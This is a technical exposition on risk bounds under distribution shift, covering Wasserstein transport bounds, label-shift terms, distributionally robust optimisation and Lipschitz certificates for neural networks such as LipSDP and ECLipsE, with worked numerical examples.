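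A small example shows that the inequality can fail. Let the label be 1 when x is positive and 0 otherwise, under both P and Q, so that covariate shift holds. The predictor f always returns 0, and the loss is min(1, |f(x) − y|). P puts mass 0.9 at −0.01 and 0.1 at +0.01, and Q does the reverse. Moving mass 0.8 a distance of 0.02 turns P into Q, so W1 = 0.016. Since f is constant, L_f = 0 and the stated bound is R_Q ≤ R_P = 0.1. The true risk on Q is 0.9, because f is wrong wherever x is positive.

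Gokavarapu and colleagues warn against trusting a small input distance. In their example, every label is 0 under P and 1 under Q, so the risk of a predictor that always outputs 0 rises from 0 to 1. They attribute this to the absence of two conditions, covariate shift and a sound sensitivity certificate, but the two-point example meets both. Their worked bound for a linear predictor is still correct because they specify that the target points have labels from the source sample, which amounts to the label-preserving assumption.

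### A repaired bound

We can repair the inequality by adding a limit on how fast the labels change. Write r(x) for the average loss at x when the label follows the label distribution at x. Under covariate shift, r is the same function for P and Q, so for any coupling π of the inputs,

R_Q − R_P = E_π[r(x′) − r(x)].

We can go from r(x) to r(x′) in two steps. Replacing f(x) by f(x′) while the label distribution stays as it was at x changes the average loss by at most L_ℓ·L_f·d(x, x′). Then we replace the label distribution at x by the one at x′ while the prediction stays at f(x′). With a loss between 0 and M, this changes the average by at most M times the total variation distance between the two label distributions. Let L_Y be the largest ratio of that total variation distance to d(x, x′). Averaging over the coupling with the smallest average distance gives

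R_Q ≤ R_P + ρ·(L_ℓ·L_f + M·L_Y).

In the two-point example, the label distributions at −0.01 and +0.01 have a total variation distance of 1, so L_Y = 1/0.02 = 50. The bound on the rise in risk is 0.016 × (0 + 50) = 0.8, which equals the true rise.

L_Y is a property of the disease and the images, so no change to the network reduces it, and it can dominate the bound. In the lesion example, two images with opposite labels are 2 apart, so L_Y is at least 1/2 if both labels are certain. A shift that brightens every image by 0.01 moves the images by 2.24 on average. If ρ is set to this average and M = 1, the label term is at least 1.12, which makes the bound vacuous for a change that nobody can see. The label-preserving cost has no such term. If the developers have good reason to believe that a shift does not change any case's diagnosis, they should use that assumption.

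Worse, L_Y is infinite whenever the inputs fill a region and the label switches abruptly inside it, since inputs on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close. Probabilistic Lipschitzness is a weaker condition that allows abrupt switches. Let φ(λ) be the probability that an input x drawn from P has some x′ for which the two label distributions differ by more than λ·d(x, x′) in total variation. The condition requires φ(λ) to stay below a stated function, which usually shrinks towards 0 as λ grows, so only a small share of inputs may lie close to an abrupt change.

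For pairs that start at any other input, the total variation distance is at most λ·d(x, x′). For the rest it is at most 1. The label term M·L_Y·ρ can therefore give way to

M·(λ·ρ + φ(λ)),

for whichever λ makes this smallest. Suppose that brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the label switches at 0.5. The inputs within 1/λ of the boundary make up a share of 2/λ, so φ(λ) = 2/λ for λ of at least 2. With ρ = 0.01 and M = 1, the best λ is about 14, and the label term is 0.28. No shift at this distance raises the risk of a constant predictor by more than 0.14, which happens when all the images in a strip of width 0.14 on one side of the boundary move just across it. The formula is too large by a factor of two, but it is finite. As with the jump in the error rate, the limit shrinks only like the square root of the distance.

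### Joint-error terms

Researchers in domain adaptation, who study how to adapt a model trained on one distribution to another, have long used a joint-error term to account for the labels. Classically, this term is the smallest sum of source risk and target risk that a single predictor in a chosen class can achieve. A small value means that one predictor fits both distributions well.

Lee and Raginsky quote a bound with a closely related term. The risk of a predictor on Q, minus the best risk in the class on Q, is at most the sum of

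- its risk on P;
- the discrepancy, which is the largest change from P to Q in the average disagreement between two predictors of the class;
- the average disagreement on Q between the best predictor for P and the best predictor for Q.

In the two-point example, the bound can be exact or vacuous, depending on the class. If the class contains the constant 0 and the true labelling rule, the rule is best on both distributions, so the last term is 0. The constant and the rule disagree on a mass of 0.1 under P and 0.9 under Q, so the discrepancy is 0.8. The bound for the constant is then 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals its true risk on Q. If the class contains only the constants 0 and 1, they disagree everywhere under both distributions, so the discrepancy is 0. But 0 is best on P and 1 is best on Q, which makes the last term 1 and the bound vacuous. Without target labels, nobody can tell how large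 this term is, because the best predictor on Q is unknown.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, report that in 2019 Zhao and colleagues criticised the joint-error term as loose and replaced it with a direct measure of label change. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the correct labels at x in the source and the target. The 2019 bound adds an input term, similar to the discrepancy, to the smaller of two averages of |f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, one over the source inputs and the other over the target inputs.

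Chen and Xia object that this average can be meaningless, because a distribution determines the labels only at inputs where it has mass. In the first brightness example (0.2 and 0.6 before, 0.3 and 0.7 after), the old data contain no image at 0.3, so f_S(0.3) can be any number between 0 and 1 without contradicting them. The average over the target inputs therefore has no definite value, and neither does the average over the source inputs, since f_T(0.2) is equally arbitrary. This problem arises whenever the two scanners never produce the same image, and no amount of data helps.

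The 2019 bound, as Chen and Xia restate it for any class of predictors, also fails on the two-point example. If the class contains only the constant 0, there is no disagreement to measure, so the input term is 0. The label term is also 0, because the labelling rule is the same in both distributions. But the risk rises by 0.8. Adding the labelling rule to the class would remove this failure.

### Measuring label change along the transport plan

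Chen and Xia compare the labels at the two ends of each move, rather than at one input. For a source input x and a target input x′, they define the pair shift as the transport distance between the label distribution at x under P and the label distribution at x′ under Q. This distance requires a metric on labels. If any two different classes are 1 apart, it equals the total variation distance. Their total pair shift, S_Y, is the average pair shift over the plan that moves the source inputs onto the target inputs. S_Y compares label distributions only at inputs where data exist, so it makes sense even if the source and target inputs do not overlap.

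The plan is the one that minimises the average distance plus β times the relative entropy between the plan and an independent pairing of the inputs. Relative entropy measures how far one distribution departs from another and is never negative. Let S_X be the minimum of this sum, so that S_X equals W1 when β = 0. The theorem also requires two rates for the loss, L_ℓ for changes in the output and K for changes in the label:

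|ℓ(u, y) − ℓ(u′, y′)| ≤ L_ℓ·‖u − u′‖ + K·d_Y(y, y′).

For binary cross-entropy with outputs between 0.01 and 0.99, L_ℓ is the 100 found earlier and K is log 99, or about 4.6. If the predictor has Lipschitz constant L_f, then

R_Q ≤ R_P + L_ℓ·L_f·S_X + K·S_Y.

The proof pairs the inputs according to the plan, then pairs the labels at each pair of inputs so that the average distance between them is as small as possible. The condition on the loss limits how much the loss can change within each pair, and averaging over the pairs gives the result. The argument does not require covariate shift. In the two-point example with β = 0, the plan moves a mass of 0.8 from label 0 to label 1, so S_Y = 0.8. With K = 1, the bound is 0.1 + 0 + 0.8 = 0.9, which equals the true risk.

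Chen and Xia use a positive β because it makes the plan unique. Without it, several plans may have the same average distance but different label changes. The scanner that adds 0.4 to every image is an example. One plan moves healthy images from 0.2 to 0.6 and tumour images from 0.6 to 1.0, so no label changes. Another matches the old healthy images at 0.2 to the new tumour images at 1.0, and the old tumour images at 0.6 to the new healthy images at 0.6, so every label changes. Both have an average distance of 0.4. For any positive β, the unique plan is an equal mixture of the two, and S_Y is 0.5. The bound therefore includes a substantial label term even though the scanner didn't change any diagnosis.

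S_Y replaces an assumed L_Y, although Chen and Xia still assume a finite L_Y when they prove that their estimate of S_Y from samples is accurate. The estimate uses labels from both distributions, so a hospital with enough labelled images to compute it could usually measure R_Q directly. The decomposition is more useful for explaining why performance fell, or for comparing many predictors, because S_X and S_Y do not depend on the predictor.

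### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

No method can recover the labels from the target inputs alone. Two target distributions can have the same input distribution but opposite labels, and any test that uses only unlabelled inputs behaves the same way on both. A two-class predictor with an error rate of 5 per cent on one has an error rate of 95 per cent on the other.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, measured the effect of such a change on selective prediction, where a system answers only if its prediction seems reliable enough. They use labelled examples to certify statistically that at least 90 per cent of the answers are correct. This is a different kind of certificate from a bound on sensitivity. Their test used five language models that sort user requests by intent, with 30 repetitions per model.

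In one set of trials, the share of requests that fit none of the known intents was raised to 30 per cent. The old answering rule was then correct on only 75.3 per cent of its answers. Reweighting the old examples to match the known new proportions increased this to 93.5 per cent, but the system answered only 45.5 per cent of requests.

In another set, they left the inputs alone and turned a fraction of the confident, correct predictions into errors. The standard correction for covariate shift weights each old example by how much more common its input has become. Here every weight is 1, so the correction does nothing. When the fraction was 5 per cent, recalibrating on fresh labels restored precision to 91.3 per cent, and the system answered 51.7 per cent of requests. At 10 per cent, none of the repetitions produced a certificate, and the system answered no requests.

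The shift was artificial, and reweighting failed because of how it was set up. The difficulty of detecting the change is more informative. Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that obtained labels for 5 per cent of the traffic. When 2.5 per cent of the confident, correct predictions had become errors, the monitor detected the change within 2,000 probes only 11.3 per cent of the time.

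## When is the bound exact?

In the brightness example, the bound was too high for the new scanner but exact for another machine at the same distance. "Exact" can therefore mean either that some distribution within the radius reaches the bound or that the distribution encountered in use comes close to it. A bound can be exact in the first sense and still be far too high for every scanner on the market. Whether a bound is exact in the first sense is a mathematical question that can be settled without data from the new scanner.

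### The worst risk within a radius

The worst risk is the supremum of the risk over the transport ball, which is the set of distributions within transport distance ρ of P. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst risk over predictors. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as a game in which the developer picks a predictor and a fictitious adversary then picks the most harmful distribution. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers of handwritten digits this way. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by about one percentage point on images with corrupted corners and by half a point on partly covered ones.

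A search through every distribution in the ball looks hopeless, while R_P + ρ·L takes only three numbers. The shift-risk bound already says that the worst risk is no larger than this. The open point is when

worst risk = R_P + ρ·L,

where L is now the exact Lipschitz constant of the composed loss, not a certificate that may exceed it. When the equality holds, nobody can lower the bound without knowing more about Q than its distance from P.

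### A worked example

Take the loss g(x) = max(0, 1 − x) for a single number x, with all the source data at x = 3 and a radius of 0.5. The source risk is 0 and the steepest slope is 1, so the bound is 0.5.

If all the data move by 0.5, to x = 2.5, the loss is still 0, because it only starts to rise below x = 1. The adversary does better by moving a small share of the data a long way. A share of 0.5/D can move a distance D, since the average distance is then 0.5. For D above 2, the loss at the new position is D − 2, so the risk is

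(0.5/D) × (D − 2) = 0.5 − 1/D.

Moving 5 per cent of the data by 10 gives a risk of 0.4, and moving 0.5 per cent by 100 gives 0.49. The worst risk on the whole line is therefore 0.5, which equals the bound, although no single distribution reaches it.

Now suppose that x must lie between −1 and 5. The longest useful move is from 3 to −1, a distance of 4. One eighth of the data can move that far, and the loss at −1 is 2, so the risk is 0.25. No allowed distribution has a higher risk, because a move of length D raises the loss by at most D − 2 (or by nothing, if D is below 2), which is no more than D/2 for D up to 4. The rise in risk is therefore at most half the average distance, or 0.25. The Lipschitz constant on this interval is still 1, so the bound is twice the worst risk.

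The pricing argument works for other losses too. For any price γ per unit of distance,

worst risk ≤ γ·ρ + E_P[max_z {g(z) − γ·d(x, z)}],

and Kuhn and colleagues give a theorem that the best choice of γ turns this into an equality, whether or not the loss is convex. The difficulty is the maximum inside the average, which for a neural network means a search over all possible images. (Some certificates that avoid the network's Lipschitz constant start from this formula.)

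### Losses that reach the bound

The slope of a convex function never decreases along a straight line. If the space is unbounded, the adversary can therefore start from any data point and get as close as desired to the steepest slope by going far enough in the right direction. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, credit Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn with the equality for piecewise linear convex losses. Cranko and colleagues prove it for all convex losses with a finite Lipschitz constant.

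The composed loss has to be convex in the input. This is true of a linear predictor f(x) = β·x with the hinge or logistic loss, but generally not of a deep network. For the linear predictor, the constant L is a norm of the weights β, and the ground metric determines which one. With weights (3, 4), L is 5 under the Euclidean metric and 3 + 4 = 7 if distance is the largest change in any one coordinate. At a radius of 0.1, the worst hinge risk is therefore exactly 0.5 above the source risk under the first metric and 0.7 above it under the second. Statisticians have long added a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss to prevent overfitting. Because the bound is exact here, adding a penalty of ρ times the norm also makes the training loss equal to the worst risk at radius ρ.

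For linear predictors, Gao and colleagues do not require the loss to be convex, only that it approaches its steepest slope as the score becomes extreme. The truncated pinball loss, one of the examples in Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, falls at rate 1 until the score favours the true class by 1, then rises gently and levels off. Although this loss is not convex, the bound is exact because the adversary only has to move scores along the steep side.

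Liu and colleagues give two conditions, each meant to be sufficient on its own, that apply to predictors of any form. Under one, the loss's average slope between some point z₀ and ever more distant points approaches L. The location of the data doesn't matter, because the starting point makes almost no difference over a long enough move. The hinge example on the whole line meets this condition. A loss with a maximum cannot meet it unless it is constant, because a limited rise over a growing distance has a slope that shrinks to zero.

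The other condition, for bounded spaces, requires a point z₀ with source data in every neighbourhood. The slope of the loss from z₀ to points at least some fixed distance away must also reach L or come arbitrarily close to it. The brightness example meets this condition because half of the old images have brightness 0.6, and the loss rises from there to full brightness with the maximum slope of 2.

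As stated, however, the second condition does not guarantee equality at every radius. At a radius of 0.5, equality would put the worst risk in the brightness example at 0.05 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.05, although the loss never exceeds 0.9. The proof relies on moving only data that start near z₀, so the share of data there times the length of the move must be at least ρ. Here that product is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The bound is therefore exact up to a radius of 0.2, where the worst risk is 0.45. Beyond that radius, the bright images are all at full brightness and the adversary has to move dark ones from 0.2 to 1.0, which raises the loss by 0.9 over a distance of 0.8. At a radius of 0.5, the worst risk is about 0.79.

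### Slopes measured from the data

In the hinge example on the interval, the steep part of the loss lies between −1 and 1, where there are no data. The adversary has to move data from 3 to 1 before the loss rises, but the Lipschitz constant does not account for this flat stretch.

Chu and colleagues replace L with the largest slope between a data point and any other point. The coupling proof still works because every pair in a coupling starts at a data point. From x = 3, the steepest line runs to x = −1 and has slope 2/4, so the new bound is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the exact worst risk. They prove that the new bound is exact whenever the adversary can get arbitrarily close to this largest slope from every data point with a move of length at least ρ. If the steepest slope differs between data points, and each is attainable with such a move, the rise in worst risk lies between ρ times the average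 of these slopes and ρ times the largest.

Another of their examples uses a bounded loss. In one dimension, the loss is 0 up to x = −1, rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. If all the data are at x = −3, the steepest line from that point on the loss curve to any other runs to x = 1 and has slope 1/4. The worst-case risk is therefore ρ/4 until the radius ρ reaches 4, when the adversary can move all the data to x = 1, where the loss is at its maximum. The ordinary bound, ρ/2, becomes vacuous at a radius of 2, where it reaches the maximum loss of 1.

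Slopes measured from the data can be finite even when the Lipschitz constant is infinite. Suppose a classifier is right on all the source data, and every input it gets wrong is at least m away from the nearest source point with the same label. The error penalty then rises from 0 to 1 across a distance of at least m, so the error rate on Q is at most ρ/m, even without a ramp.

These slopes are hard to compute because each one involves a search over all inputs, and Chu and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. The slopes also depend on which points count as data. A result for 5,000 test images covers shifts of those images, but the hospital's other images may lie closer to a steep part of the loss.

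### How far a non-convex loss can fall short

Cranko and colleagues limit the slack, the difference between R_P + ρ·L and the worst risk, by comparing the loss with its convex envelope. This is the largest convex function ḡ that is nowhere above g. Because ḡ never exceeds g, the worst risk for g is at least the worst risk for ḡ. The equality for convex losses applies to ḡ, so its worst risk is E_P[ḡ] + ρ·L̄, where L̄ is its Lipschitz constant. Subtracting this from R_P + ρ·L gives

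slack ≤ ρ·(L − L̄) + E_P[g − ḡ].

The slack is also at most ρ·L, because the worst risk is never below R_P.

The W-shaped loss g(x) = | |x| − 1 | illustrates the formula. Its envelope is 0 between −1 and 1 and equals g elsewhere. Both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 1 and differ by at most 1, so the slack is at most 1 however large the radius. But the formula can overestimate the slack. If all the data are at x = 0, it allows a slack of up to 1, while the true slack is 0 because moving a point far enough raises the loss by nearly 1 per unit of distance.

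For a non-constant loss with a maximum on an unbounded space, the formula gives only the trivial limit ρ·L on the slack, because a convex function that is bounded above must be constant, which makes L̄ = 0. The slack can be that large because, as Cranko and colleagues point out, no shift can raise the risk if all the data sit where the loss is highest.

### A few points moved very far

The proof by Chu and colleagues describes a nearly worst-case distribution. This distribution keeps most of the mass at each data point in place and moves a share of ρ/D a distance D, to where the loss is much higher.

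Kuhn and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the worst case then includes rare disasters that are absent from the test data. A set defined by a limit on relative entropy from P leaves them out, since its distributions can only reweight values that already occur. For a change of scanner, though, this emphasis is unhelpful. Brightening every 224 by 224 image by 0.01 moves the images the same average distance, 2.24, as changing one image in every hundred from completely black to completely white. A radius large enough to allow a faint change to all images therefore also allows a total change to a few.

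Cranko and colleagues connect the transport ball with adversarial attacks, which alter each input to increase the loss. The usual attack may move every input by up to the same distance ρ. If the attacker can instead set a different limit for each input, with the limits averaging at most ρ, the attack achieves exactly the worst risk over the transport ball. This requires that the loss is continuous, that the source distribution lies on a closed and bounded set, and that no single point has positive probability. The last requirement matters in the hinge example, where an attacker who has to move all the mass at x = 3 together achieves a risk of 0, while one who can split it achieves 0.25.

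### Making long moves more expensive

The transport distance of order k is the k-th root of the smallest average k-th power of the distance moved. The Wasserstein-2 distance is the case k = 2, and it gives more weight to long moves than W1 does. As k goes to infinity, only the longest move counts, so the radius caps how far any point can move. These distances are never smaller than W1, so a ball of the same radius contains fewer distributions. The bound R_P + ρ·L still holds, but it is usually no longer exact.

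In the hinge example at order 2, the share of the data that moves, multiplied by D², must be at most 0.25. The risk is then 0.25 × (D − 2)/D², which is largest at D = 4. There the adversary moves 1/64 of the data and raises the risk to only 0.031, even when points can move anywhere on the line. If no point can move more than 0.5, the risk stays at 0.

For small radii, a short calculation gives the worst risk at each order. Let s(x) be the slope of the loss at a source point x in the steepest direction. If the adversary moves the point a short distance t(x) in that direction, the loss rises by about s(x)·t(x).

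- At order 1, only the average of t is limited, so the adversary moves only the points with the steepest slope. The rise in risk is about ρ times the maximum of s.
- At order 2, the limit is on the average of t². The best plan makes t proportional to s, and the rise is about ρ·√(E_P[s²]), the radius times the root-mean-square slope.
- With a cap, every point moves by ρ, and the rise is about ρ·E_P[s], the radius times the average slope.

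In the brightness example, the slope is 0 at the dark images and 2 at the bright ones. The maximum slope is 2, the root-mean-square is 1.41, and the average is 1. The new scanner brightens every image by 0.1, so its distance from the old one is 0.1 at every order. At this radius, the worst risk is 0.25 at order 1, 0.19 at order 2 and 0.15 with a cap. The new scanner's true risk is also 0.15, so it reaches the worst risk with a cap.

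Uneven shifts require a larger radius at order 2 or with a cap than at order 1. If one image in five goes from brightness 0.2 to 0.7 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.1 at order 1, 0.22 at order 2 and 0.5 with a cap.

Higher orders can also keep the worst-case squared error finite when predictions are unbounded. At order 1, an adversary can make the risk arbitrarily large at any positive radius by moving a tiny share of the data far enough. At order 2, the worst risk of a linear predictor with fixed labels is exactly (√R_P + ρ·‖β‖)², one of the equalities that Chu and colleagues cover. With R_P = 0.04, ‖β‖ = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the worst risk is 0.16.

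For other predictors, Gao and colleagues propose adding the small-radius term to the training loss. This is gradient regularisation, which penalises the slope of the loss at the training points. It is much easier to compute than a Lipschitz constant because it needs only the gradients at those points. They use it to train generative networks, which produce artificial images.

But the slope at the data can underestimate how much the risk rises, so it is not a certificate. In the hinge example, the slope at x = 3 is 0, so the small-radius formula gives no rise in risk, although the worst risk at order 2 is 0.031. Liu and colleagues bound the formula's error at order 2 by ρ² times a limit on how fast the gradient can change between a data point and any other input. Networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, generally have no such limit because their gradient jumps.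 For smoother networks, a certificate would require a proof that the limit holds over the whole input space, much as a Lipschitz constant does.

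## How is a sensitivity certificate computed for a network?

In the brightness example, the Lipschitz constant can be read off a graph. A network with thousands of inputs can't be graphed this way, so developers need a proof. They usually prove an upper bound on the predictor's Lipschitz constant L_f and multiply it by the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which is √2 for cross-entropy on logits.

A feedforward network alternates two steps. It multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds constants (biases), then applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers. Each number with its activation function is a neuron. With one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the network is

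f(x) = A_1·ReLU(A_0·x + b_0) + b_1.

A ReLU has slope 1 where its input is positive and slope 0 where it is negative. By the chain rule, the gradient of a network with k hidden layers is a product of matrices, which Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, write as

∇f(x) = A_k·D_k(x)·A_{k−1} ⋯ D_1(x)·A_0.

Each D_i(x) is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of one layer's neurons, and only these slopes depend on x. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. In the Euclidean metric, L_f is the largest spectral norm of the gradient over all inputs.

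One could try every combination of zeros and ones on the diagonals, but a network with 300 hidden neurons has 2^300 of them, or about 10^90. Even the largest norm among them may exceed L_f, because some combinations do not occur at any input. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard, so practical methods compute upper bounds. A network with two neurons is enough to compare them:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

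Here A_0 is the column (1, −1), A_1 is the row (1, 1), and the biases are zero. The true Lipschitz constant is 1.

### Sampled gradients

On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the gradient norm over all inputs (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Deep-learning software can compute the gradient at any chosen input, but the largest norm in a sample of inputs is only a lower bound on the constant, as is the largest ratio over sampled pairs of images.

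A narrow bump shows how far off it can be:

h(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.001) + 10·ReLU(x − 0.002).

This network returns 0 everywhere except between 0 and 0.002, where its output rises with slope 10 to a height of 0.01 and falls back again. If developers compute the gradient at 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, the probability that every point misses the bump is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. They would then estimate the Lipschitz constant as 0 when it is actually 10. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) raises the same objection to a published method that estimates local constants from sampled gradients.

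A lower bound is still useful alongside a certificate because the true constant lies between the two. If they are close, the certificate is tight.

### The norm-product bound

The layers of a network form a chain of functions, so their Lipschitz constants can be multiplied, like those of the predictor and the loss. The constant of a ReLU is 1, and that of a matrix multiplication is the matrix's spectral norm, so

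L_f ≤ ‖A_k‖ · ‖A_{k−1}‖ ⋯ ‖A_0‖.

This is the norm-product bound. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, call it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, because it needs only one number per layer. Developers usually find that number by power iteration. They start with a random vector, multiply it by A and then by the transpose of A, rescale it to length 1, and repeat. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that A stretches most.

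Power iteration is not strictly sound. Its estimate is the stretch of a particular vector, which is at most the spectral norm, so a run that stops early returns too small a number. A safe alternative uses the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For any m, the trace of (AᵀA)^m, raised to the power 1/(2m), is at least the spectral norm of A and at most n^(1/(2m)) times that norm, where n is the number of columns. With n = 100 and m = 64, which takes six successive squarings of AᵀA, the overestimate is less than 4 per cent.

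In the two-ReLU network for |x|, both weight matrices have norm √2, so the norm-product bound is 2, twice the true Lipschitz constant. The bound is too large because it relies only on the fact that a ReLU's output changes no faster than its input. Absolute-value neurons also have that property, and replacing the two ReLUs with them gives a network that computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 2. Any method that gives less than 2 for the ReLU network must therefore use another property of ReLUs.

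A bound by Combettes and Pesquet, which Pintore and Després prove again in a simpler way, uses the fact that the slopes are never negative. Any slope between 0 and 1 can be written as (1 + z)/2, with z between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the gradient is then half of A_1·A_0 plus half of A_1·Z·A_0, where Z is a diagonal matrix of such numbers, so

L_f ≤ ½‖A_1·A_0‖ + ½‖A_1‖·‖A_0‖.

For |x|, A_1·A_0 = 1 − 1 = 0, and the bound is ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1, which is exact. But each hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so 20 layers give about a million. In tests in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025), this method failed on 20-layer networks with a ten-minute time limit.

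If distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, the norm product can also be tightened with little extra computation. Pintore and Després replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together, and take the norm once at the end. Suppose one layer multiplies only the first coordinate by 10 and the next layer multiplies only the second by 10. The norm product is 10 × 10 = 100, although no coordinate grows by a factor of more than 10. The norm of the combined matrix is 10.

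### LipSDP

Fazlyab and colleagues use the range of the slopes more fully in a method they call LipSDP. Take two inputs that differ by v. The input of neuron i then changes by a_i, the i-th entry of A_0·v, and its output changes by some amount u_i. Because the slope lies between 0 and 1, u_i lies between 0 and a_i, and therefore

u_i·(a_i − u_i) ≥ 0.

The network's output changes by A_1·u. To certify a Lipschitz constant of √c, we have to show that ‖A_1·u‖² ≤ c·‖v‖². It is enough to find non-negative multipliers t_i such that, for all v and u,

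‖A_1·u‖² − c·‖v‖² + 2·Σ t_i·u_i·(a_i − u_i) ≤ 0.

For changes that the network can produce, the sum over the neurons is never negative. The remaining terms must then be at most zero, which is the claim. With T for the diagonal matrix of multipliers, the condition is the LipSDP matrix inequality for one hidden layer:

```
[ −c·I       A_0ᵀ·T          ]
[ T·A_0      A_1ᵀ·A_1 − 2T   ]   ⪯ 0
```

The notation ⪯ 0 means that the matrix's quadratic form is never positive. The matrix's entries are linear in c and the multipliers, so finding the smallest c is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

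For |x|, set both multipliers and c to 1. The matrix becomes

```
[ −1    1   −1 ]
[  1   −1    1 ]
[ −1    1   −1 ]
```

and its quadratic form is −(v − u_1 + u_2)², which is never positive. LipSDP therefore certifies a constant of exactly 1. Other multipliers do worse. If both equal t, the smallest constant they certify is √t when t is at least 1, and they certify nothing when t is below 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues also allow multipliers that couple pairs of neurons, but these are not sound. They rest on the claim that the difference between two neurons' outputs also changes at a rate between 0 and 1 relative to the difference between their inputs. This fails when one ReLU's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −1 to 0, because the difference between the inputs stays the same but the difference between the outputs changes by 1. The error can produce false certificates. For the network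 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), a coupling multiplier of ½ satisfies the matrix inequality for every positive c, which would make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily small. Yet the output falls from 0 to −1 as x goes from −1 to 0. Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds almost coincide with a lower bound when they use all the coupling multipliers, but this does not show how tight a sound version is. Syed and Hu avoid the problem by requiring T to be diagonal.

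The sound version of LipSDP can still be loose. It gives 2 for the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which returns x and so has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The biases do not appear in the inequality, so any certificate must hold for every network with the same weights. One of these is ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(1 − x), which has slope 2 between −1 and 1 because both neurons are active there.

The main obstacle is the size of the matrix, which has a row for every input and every hidden neuron. Developers can save time by using one multiplier per layer instead of one per neuron, but this usually gives a looser bound. For networks of 30 to 70 layers, Xu and Sivaranjani found that LipSDP exceeded their 60-minute limit. They had to split each network into ten-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' constants, which reintroduces some of the looseness of the norm product.

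### One layer at a time

In a deeper network, the LipSDP matrix links only neighbouring layers, so one can work through it from the input to the output. Xu and Sivaranjani introduced such a method, ECLipsE, in 2024. It solves a small semidefinite program at each layer. Its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a formula instead. Start with M_0 = I and, for each hidden layer i, compute

- G_i = A_{i−1}·M_{i−1}⁻¹·A_{i−1}ᵀ;
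- T_i = I/‖G_i‖;
- M_i = 2T_i − T_i·G_i·T_i.

The certificate is the square root of ‖A_k·M_k⁻¹·A_kᵀ‖. The matrix M_i carries forward the information the method needs about the earlier layers, including the directions in which they stretch their input, whereas the norm product keeps only one number per layer.

For |x|, G_1 has norm 2, so T_1 = ½·I and the certificate is √2, or about 1.41. This lies between the norm product of 2 and the LipSDP value of 1. Syed and Hu show that the certificate remains sound when T_i is multiplied by any factor s between 0 and 2. Here the certificate becomes √(2/s), which is 1.24 for s = 1.3 and approaches the true value of 1 as s approaches 2. Because no single factor is best for every network, they propose computing several variants and keeping the smallest result, which is valid because each result is an upper bound. One variant replaces the norm of G_i with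 sums of absolute values along its rows, which takes less time to compute.

For four three-layer networks trained on MNIST images of handwritten digits, ECLipsE-Fast gave bounds between 18.8 and 19.9. The best of the new variants reduced them by 3 to 8 per cent, to between 17.3 and 19.0. For a random network with 100 layers of 100 neurons, the bound fell from 74.6 to 67.6. Syed and Hu do not report lower bounds, so it is unknown how far these bounds are above the true Lipschitz constants.

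Even a certificate of 17.3 is large for the shift-risk bound. Using cross-entropy multiplies it by √2, giving about 24.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 digit by 0.01 moves the image by 0.28, so the bound on the increase in average loss is 6.9. Assigning each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth gives a loss of only 2.3.

### Certificates for a region

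Many neurons cannot switch between active and inactive within a small region, so their slopes are fixed there. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local uses this to certify a ball around a chosen input. At each layer, the method has a bound on how fast each neuron's input can change. Multiplying this bound by the ball's radius gives an interval that contains the neuron's input, and therefore a range for its slope. The method uses this narrower range in the calculation for the next layer.

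On the ball of radius 1 around x = 2, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has one neuron whose input stays between 1 and 3 and another whose input stays between −3 and −1. Their slopes are therefore exactly 1 and 0, so the certificate is 1, whereas global LipSDP gives 2.

The method is sound only if the slope ranges are correct. Xu and Sivaranjani's general rule correctly takes the smallest and largest slope over the interval, but the formula they print for tanh neurons fails when the interval contains 0. Between −1 and 1, it gives a maximum slope of 0.42, although tanh has slope 1 at 0. Their reported experiments use other activation functions. Numerical errors may also cause a semidefinite solver to return multipliers that slightly violate the inequality, so Xu and Sivaranjani check the inequality after each solution and use a formula instead if it fails.

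The tests used random networks with five inputs and two outputs. The largest had 70 layers, and the widest had 120 neurons per layer. The most accurate version of the method took about as long on one processor core as the split LipSDP took on three. The version that uses only formulas took almost no time. For a network with 40 layers of 100 neurons, the most accurate version's bound was more than ten million times smaller than the split LipSDP's. But its bound covers only a ball of radius 1, while the split LipSDP's covers the whole input space, so much of the difference may come from the smaller region.

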